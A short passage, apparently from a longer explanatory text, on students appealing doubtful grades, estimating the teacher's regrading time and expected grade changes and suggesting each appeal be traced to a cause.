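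Students can also flag doubtful grades by appealing. If 20 students in the class of 100 asked for a fresh mark, the teacher would need 3.3 hours to regrade their reports, and about four grades would rise at the Texas success rate. The appeals would be most useful to the course if the teacher looked for a cause each time, because a square root lost from one report may also be missing from the reports of students who did not appeal.
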